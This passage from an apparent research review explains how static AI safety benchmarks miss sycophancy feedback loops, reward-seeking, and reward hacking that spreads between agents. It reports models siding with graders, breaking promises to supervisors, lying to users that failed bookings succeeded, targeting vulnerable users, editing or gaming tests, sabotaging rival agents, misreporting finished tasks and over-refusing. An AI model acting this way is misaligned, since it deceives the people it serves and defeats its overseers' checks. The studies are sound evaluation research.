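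The developers knew that the world changes. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs, which an older test of harmful content would not cover. Another suggested something closer to feedback, that as a community uses a model more, people's expectations of it may shift, and so may their idea of what counts as safe. But they worried more about test prompts leaking into training data, and about saturation, when every model scores so well that the test can't separate them. One also raised Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

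The participants working in industry evaluated deployed systems with internal tests instead of relying on published benchmarks. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Li, Tang and colleagues recruited their five participants through professional contacts and social media, so the interviews help explain why benchmarks go stale but cannot show how common this is.

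### Measuring and selecting

The comparison with fairness depends on the difference between recording a metric and enforcing it. In the one-step lending model of Liu and colleagues, the harm to the protected group comes from a rule that makes the bank equalise acceptance rates. An auditor who only recorded the unequal rates would change nothing.

A model's safety score has effects when a developer trains a model to raise it or uses it to decide which version to release. Reading the score alone does not change the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a mild form of this effect called adaptive overfitting, in which a developer who repeatedly tests and adjusts a model gradually fits it to the benchmark, even without training on any of the test prompts.

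Selecting the model with the best score can make that score misleading, even when selection doesn't change the models. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful reply to 5% of prompts, and tests each version on a separate random sample of 200 prompts. The versions will fail on about 10 prompts on average, but the best one will typically fail on only 3 or 4 by luck, which makes its failure rate appear to be about 2%. On 200 new prompts, it would fail on about 10. If the developer releases this version, it will be as safe as the others, but the developer will underestimate its failure rate by more than half.

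Selection does more damage if a model can raise its score by getting worse at something the test does not measure. A model that refuses everything, including legitimate requests, gets full marks on a test containing only harmful prompts. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the catalogue, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour and so cannot detect refusals of legitimate requests.

*IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, scores both harmful statements and failures to share information that a model has. Most of the models it tested made few harmful statements. Major safety benchmarks do not score withheld information, and the paper suggests that training may have reduced only the harm that developers measure. Its results are consistent with that explanation but do not test it, and they did not support the paper's prediction that models with more intense safety training would withhold more.

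The theory depends on how a score goes wrong. Let M be the measured score, G the quality the developer wants and ξ the discrepancy between them:

M = G + ξ

Choosing models with a high score M selects for high real quality G, a high discrepancy ξ, or both. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases, which depend on how often G and ξ take extreme values. If extreme values are more common for G than for ξ, the highest scores mostly reflect real quality, and further selection continues to help. As extreme values of ξ become more common, further selection first stops helping and then does harm, because the highest-scoring models are increasingly those with the largest errors in their scores.

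Developers often train language models against a reward model, a separate model that predicts which replies people would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality, as judged by a more reliable reward model. The same problem can arise when the reward comes from users' approval.

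One precaution is to measure agents with a different score from the one used to select them. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents on ratings from one AI evaluator and tested them with another, so that an agent could not do well merely by learning the first evaluator's quirks. This would not help if both evaluators missed the same problems.

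The lending result also depends on a second step that these examples lack. A fairness rule changes the bank's policy, and the new loans then change the borrowers. Training on a safety score changes the model, which corresponds to changing the bank's policy. The second step would require the model to then change the people or systems it interacts with. Without that step, selection can still produce a worse model, but the problem is a faulty target rather than feedback from deployment.

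### Safety scores and general capability

Choosing a model by its safety score may also mean choosing it for something else that the score reflects. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this with 26 chat models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They combined results from a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then compared the ranking on that score with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical:

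| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval (treating groups alike in decisions) | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (avoiding stereotypes) | −37% |
| Sycophancy (not simply repeating the user's opinion) | −67% |

A developer who chose among these models by their ETHICS scores would mostly have been selecting for capability, and could have presented an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Choosing by the sycophancy test would have favoured less capable models. A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation.

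Those results describe models that developers have long since replaced, and later studies have mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose dangerous tools, found that this tendency was largely unrelated to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most likely to choose such tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also rated highly for capability, was much less likely to choose them.

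Wang and colleagues found that a safety benchmark's correlation with general knowledge can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. Average accuracy across the two kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, while accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get an official R-Judge score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A developer who selected on that score alone could therefore prefer a model that doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

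### Training that favours the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about training on a score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

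To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of writing code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is then:

Gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy does

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

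Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
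|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks safer than the early one if the models believe that honesty earns the reward, but much less safe if they believe that finishing the task does. A benchmark run under only one of these beliefs would rank the versions clearly without showing that the ranking could reverse.

The evidence for a trend across training comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Training on the documents may also have had side effects, since the early version broke its promise less often after training on either set. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model would behave.

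A second comparison is better evidence that the training itself matters. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on one of the coding-style choices. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The same kind of training can therefore have a much weaker effect on a different model.

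## Feedback between a deployed model and its users

In the reward-seeking experiments, the grader's preferences stayed fixed while the model trained. When a chatbot's users do the grading, their preferences may change as they use it. The loop has four steps:

1. A model answers people's messages.
2. Users reward some answers, by pressing a thumbs-up button or by coming back.
3. The developer trains the next model to give more answers of that kind.
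4. The next model meets people whose habits and expectations the earlier one has already affected.

Without the fourth step, user approval is just a faulty training target. That step would make the process resemble the lending models.

An invented example shows what the fourth step can add. A developer trains a model on a mix of two scores, where w is the weight on user approval:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

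A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the flattering reply once w passes a tipping point:

Tipping point = quality gap / (quality gap + approval gap) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4

With w at 0.3, training favors the candid reply. If months of flattery make candid replies less welcome, and the approval gap grows from 0.3 to 0.5, the tipping point falls to about 0.29. The developer then trains the model to flatter, even though w hasn't changed. If users tire of flattery and the gap shrinks to 0.1, the tipping point rises to 0.67. The feedback loop can therefore amplify or dampen flattery, depending on how users' approval changes with exposure to it.

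### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

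OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example above, this would be like raising w past the tipping point. The account gives no weights, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not an established cause.

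Before the release, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed datasets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | No problem that stopped the release |
| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
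| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The A/B test involved real users, so it avoided the problem of unrepresentative prompts. But it measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the training signal. If users reward flattery, that bias raises the model's scores in both training and the test.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had not explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and went ahead. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, described a sharper disagreement. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, and the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that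 users kept coming back.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

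The episode is good evidence for the first three steps of the loop but provides little evidence about the fourth, because the problem was visible within three days, too soon for the new version to have changed its users much. OpenAI did notice that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. That change in use affected which failures mattered most, but it might have happened whatever the model's personality.

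Restoring the old version of ChatGPT did not eliminate such problems either. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates some of the first signs to March, a month before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times found nearly 50 cases of users having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these users went to hospital and three died. We cannot tell from this count how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

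### What users reward

Controlled experiments support OpenAI's view that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each discuss a real conflict in their lives with an AI model, which was sycophantic in half the conditions and non-sycophantic in the other half. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

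Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

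The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with regret, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. Training on these ratings would therefore penalize the first kind of harm and reward the second.

Developers can filter user approval before it reaches a model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share of problematic ones, so the reward model neither passed on the strong bias that raw ratings would suggest nor corrected the problem.

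The share of rated interactions that carried these risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues say new models may have changed who used Claude and how. Users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or complaints about simple errors may have become rarer, which would make risky conversations a larger share of the feedback. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

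### Training on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the first three steps of the loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used language models to play its users. In each round, the simulated users gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained the model on it.

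In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that their bookings had succeeded.

Another experiment tested whether a small minority of users could make a model behave harmfully. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as the urge to take drugs, and 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging these urges. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

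Average scores can hide this kind of targeting. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations from that population, about 20 would involve susceptible users. Even if the model gave all 20 a harmful reply, its overall failure rate would be only 2%. Prompts without personal details might produce no failures at all. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the original model.

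Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding general safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

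These experiments used small models and simulated users who reacted by the same rules in every round, so they left out the fourth step of the loop. Training on user approval probably contributed to sycophancy in a later commercial case, the GPT-4o update, but that case did not show that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

### Feedback without retraining

A model can also adapt during use while its parameters stay fixed, because the text it reads before replying includes its earlier outputs and people's reactions to them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that this can let a deployed model exploit flaws in a reward signal.

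Suppose an AI agent writes a charity's weekly appeal and sees how much money each one raises. An appeal that exaggerates a crisis does well, so the agent exaggerates more the next week. After ten weeks the appeals may be false, although the agent would still write an honest first appeal in a fresh test.

Pan and colleagues described such behaviour in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026) found that it persists in newer models. When given feedback from faulty test cases, even the latest coding models often exploited it instead of keeping to the intended task. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

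Conversations can escalate in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. Users asked Claude to confirm an idea, Claude did, and they built on it. When users asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send, the risk more often stayed level. A test of the first reply would miss the escalation, but a simulated 50-turn conversation could include it.

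### Randomised trials of prolonged use

Evidence for the fourth step has to come from studies that follow people over time. In an early trial, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a chatbot daily for a week and were less lonely after each session. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins supportive. Later trials ran longer and compared more alternatives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen person. In another, six weeks with a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being compared with having no such app.

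*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People who spent more time using the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study cannot show that longer use caused these outcomes. It also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

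A larger trial varied the model's behaviour directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with its user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions at five settings, and the participants talked to them every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later. The table shows the effect of relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The first two rows are in points on 100-point scales:

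| Outcome a month after the start | One conversation | Four weeks of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

A trial of single conversations would have missed the first two effects and overestimated how much people enjoy a relationship-seeking model. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about ending the conversations, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional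 person came to like the model less while missing it more.

These results matter for the choice of training signal. A developer who trained on ratings from experienced users would reward relationship-seeking behaviour less than one who trained on first impressions. A developer who trained on return visits might reward it more, if people's growing wish for companionship brings them back. But Kirk and colleagues measured what people said they wanted, not how often they later used such products.

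*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI.

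The differences were small, and the trial covered topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, so ordinary use might have weaker effects. The change in willingness to ask for advice also appeared early, so a shorter trial might have detected it. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human interaction, but companionship may affect people differently from occasional advice.

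Letting people choose a model's personality may not prevent these effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### What people can do with a model's help

The same limit applies to tests for dangerous knowledge. A benchmark can record whether a model gives a harmful answer, but a person may also ask follow-up questions, notice mistakes and combine several answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that static benchmarks cannot capture harms that emerge through such exchanges. They propose measuring harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance on a harmful task, or on a safe substitute for it:

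Uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

Their design compares people using ordinary tools, the model alone, and people working with the model. Suppose these groups complete 20%, 40% and 50% of a task. People working with the model then do 2.5 times as well as people using ordinary tools (the uplift) and 1.25 times as well as the model alone. Testing only the model would miss the gain over the model alone.

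Published estimates of uplift are still imprecise. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.5 when participants used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Two of its studies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 2.1 and 1.5, and the 1.5 was not statistically significant. An OpenAI study of a related task found 1.15, also not significant. Some of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had only 8 or 10 people in each group, and others did not report their sample sizes. All these models are now well behind the most capable ones.

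An uplift trial is still a snapshot if participants use the model only once. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend varying how much training and repeated practice participants get. They also suggest using trials of older models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, then checking the predictions with human trials. These predictions could become too low if users grow more skilled while the benchmarks stay the same.

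The baseline for measuring uplift can change too. Suppose people complete 10% of a task with ordinary tools, 20% with one model and 30% with its successor. The successor's uplift is threefold compared with the original tools, but only 1.5-fold if the first model has since become an ordinary tool and therefore part of the baseline.

### What a better snapshot test could catch

A fixed test would probably have caught part of the GPT-4o problem. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, argued that OpenAI's central failure was having no measurement that showed something was wrong with the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he asks what the tests would have shown.

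Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people described a dispute and other users voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models tested told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. This method needs only fixed prompts and single replies, so OpenAI could have compared the updated GPT-4o with its predecessor in the same way. Since sycophancy was common in all the models, a comparison between versions would have been easier to interpret than a pass mark. Even if the update had scored worse, OpenAI might have made the same decision, because it would have had to weigh the score against the favourable A/B results.

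Better snapshot tests can also cover longer exchanges. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests chatbots over several turns with users who have withdrawn from other people and become almost wholly dependent on the chatbot. It can show whether a model encourages their dependence, but not how many people become dependent because of the model, since the dependence is part of the script.

| Failure | Can a snapshot test catch it? | What the test needs |
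|---|---|---|
| Flattery in a single reply | Yes | Known cases and a comparison with the previous version |
| Harm aimed at a small group of users | Yes, if testers include the group | Personal details in prompts and separate scores for each group |
| Escalation or reward hacking within a session | Often | Many turns, with realistic reactions to each output |
| Fading enjoyment and growing attachment | No | The same people, followed for weeks |
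| Changed expectations that affect the next model's training | No | The same people, followed across several models |

The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues provide evidence on growing attachment and on changes in what people expect from others. In both trials, the researchers did not go on to train a new model on the participants' changed preferences and give it back to them. Researchers have evidence for each half of the loop, but these trials do not show whether the effects would grow or fade over several generations of models.

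## Risks that appear when AI agents interact

Feedback among AI agents is easier to study than feedback between a model and its users, because researchers can run the loop in a laboratory without waiting months for people to change. One agent's output becomes part of another's input, and the second agent's output may then reach the first. In the notation used earlier, the induced distribution D(θ) includes whatever the agents write to one another, while a test of one agent alone measures only its risk on D₀.

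### Why a group can differ from its members

Suppose each agent in a chain of five makes a serious mistake 2% of the time and passes on its work unchecked. The chance of at least one mistake along the chain is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams that combined the work of separate agents without checking it amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. When a central coordinator checked the work first, the factor was 4.4.

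Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and had separate copies of Anthropic's Claude carry them out. A model that would refuse the whole campaign may accept each piece, so a test of refusals on single requests would miss the danger.

Agents may also react to one another in ways that a test of one agent cannot trigger. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson recounts, several agents shared a codebase, and each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language. The agents often escalated to shutting down or sabotaging their rivals.

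### Cheating that spreads among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on imitation. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of 17 experiments, then ran them with six commercial models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

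When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Part of what looked like a group effect therefore came from wording that a single-agent test could have included.

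The comparison of 94% with 4% does not establish cause by itself, because the live agents wrote the record and Vaid did not choose who would see a cheat. A problem that makes cheating easy could produce both the first cheat and the later ones. Other experiments avoided this difficulty by planting the record and varying the number of accepted cheats in it:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
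|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Because the experimenter set the number of cheats, these differences are good evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes more cheating. The effect is not universal, though, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where its record contained an accepted cheat.

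Cheats that were caught could still lead other agents to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. One likely reason is that the record provides a working method as well as a sign of approval. Approval still matters, because adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

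Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When those 64 agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

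In these networks, the experimenter varied whether an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another and whether the honest agents posted warnings. Apart from placing the planted cheater, the experimenter did not control which agents had a cheating neighbour. The gap between 44% and 2% shows that cheating clustered along the links, as it would if it spread from neighbour to neighbour, but some of the gap may have other causes. Cheating grew more common over time, so an agent in a late round was more likely both to cheat and to have a neighbour who did. An agent's own earlier cheating may also have prompted its neighbour to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had not seen anyone cheat.

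The 42-point gap therefore does not measure the effect of one cheating neighbour. The evidence for a causal effect comes mainly from the planted records. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks cheated. The total of 20,111 overstates the study's breadth, because it counts an agent again in every round and 16,129 of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

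Anderson describes OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on a real company during a cybersecurity test. It is also unclear how much these agents influenced one another. In their written reasoning, some cited what other agents were doing as a reason to continue, but the agents would probably have found their shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How a low individual rate can become a high group rate

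An invented rule, which is not Vaid's model, shows how imitation can add up. Suppose an agent cheats 2% of the time if none of its neighbours cheated in the previous round, and 44% of the time if at least one did. If x is the present cheating rate, k is the number of neighbours and neighbours cheat independently, then:

Next rate = 0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − x)^k)

The term in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one neighbour cheated. Every agent scores 2% in an isolated test, but the group's rate depends heavily on how many neighbours each agent can see:

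| Neighbours | After one round | After five rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 30% | 38% |

When cheating is rare, each cheat is seen by k neighbours and raises each neighbour's chance of cheating by 0.42, so it leads to about 0.42k more cheats in the next round. With one or two neighbours, this number is below 1 and each outbreak fades. With four, it is about 1.7, so cheating grows until most agents already have a cheating neighbour. A group test that stopped after one round would find cheating rates of 3% to 5%, which give little indication of whether cheating will fade or grow.

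The rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model cheats 5% of the time alone, but a cheating neighbour adds only 10 percentage points. With four neighbours, its cheating rate settles at about 8%. A developer who relied on the isolated test would choose the first model, which cheats nearly five times as often in the group. Halving the first model's isolated rate to 1% would lower its group rate only from 38% to 36%, but halving the effect of a cheating neighbour would lower the group rate to 8%.

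Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a comparable threshold for agents that use one another's accepted programs as examples:

R = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of examples, θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and u₀ is its chance of passing when none is. If a small share x of the accepted programs are cheats, the chance of drawing one among the k examples is about kx, so new cheats appear at a rate of about kxθ₁. Honest programs appear at a rate of about u₀, so the next share of cheats is about kxθ₁/u₀, which is Rx. A small share of cheats therefore grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

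The same agent can therefore be safe on easy tasks and risky on hard ones, because hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. With five examples and a θ₁ of 10%, R is about 0.6 on tasks the agent solves 80% of the time and about 1.7 on tasks it solves 30% of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested this with chains of agents. The first agent had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and each later agent saw only the accepted programs of the one before it. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the first agent had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it increased. As cheating increased, the code gained more comments that presented the cheat as legitimate.

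Models differed greatly in how readily they copied cheats. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again using the error messages, it cheated in about 25% of those cases. Testing only first attempts would have missed this.

### Conventions and biases that no single agent shows

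Groups of agents can also develop shared habits that no member had at the start. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

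Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first choice. A simpler game with two letters, M and Q, shows how this happens. After two failed interactions, an agent with one history chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. The bias lay in how the model responded to experience, so a test of its first choice could not detect it.

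Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups settled on the favoured word more reliably. For one combination of model and word pair, the result was certain with two agents, while for another combination it still varied in groups of around 10,000. Groups of models with similar starting preferences also settled on different words. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

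Despite these results, tests of individual agents can predict how a group will behave if they cover the situations that the group will create. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible short history, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. The simulations closely matched runs with real language models. Researchers can list every situation when a game has two words and the agents have short memories, but they cannot do so for agents that share a large body of code or exchange emails for months.

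### Agents in a live deployment

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents in a more open setting. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 and had long-term memory, email accounts, access to a chat server and control of a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and damaged their owners' systems. They sometimes reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Other problems involved more than one agent. For example, one agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider could edit, then shared them with another agent without being asked. In another case, two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent message, but both checked it through the account described in the message as compromised, so their agreement provided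 less protection than two independent checks would have.

The eleven main case studies show that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often. The participants were looking for failures and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The software was at an early stage, and scheduled tasks frequently failed to run. People also initiated most of the agents' actions. There was no matching trial in which a single agent received the same requests, so the cases cannot show how much interaction added to the risk.

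### When interaction helps

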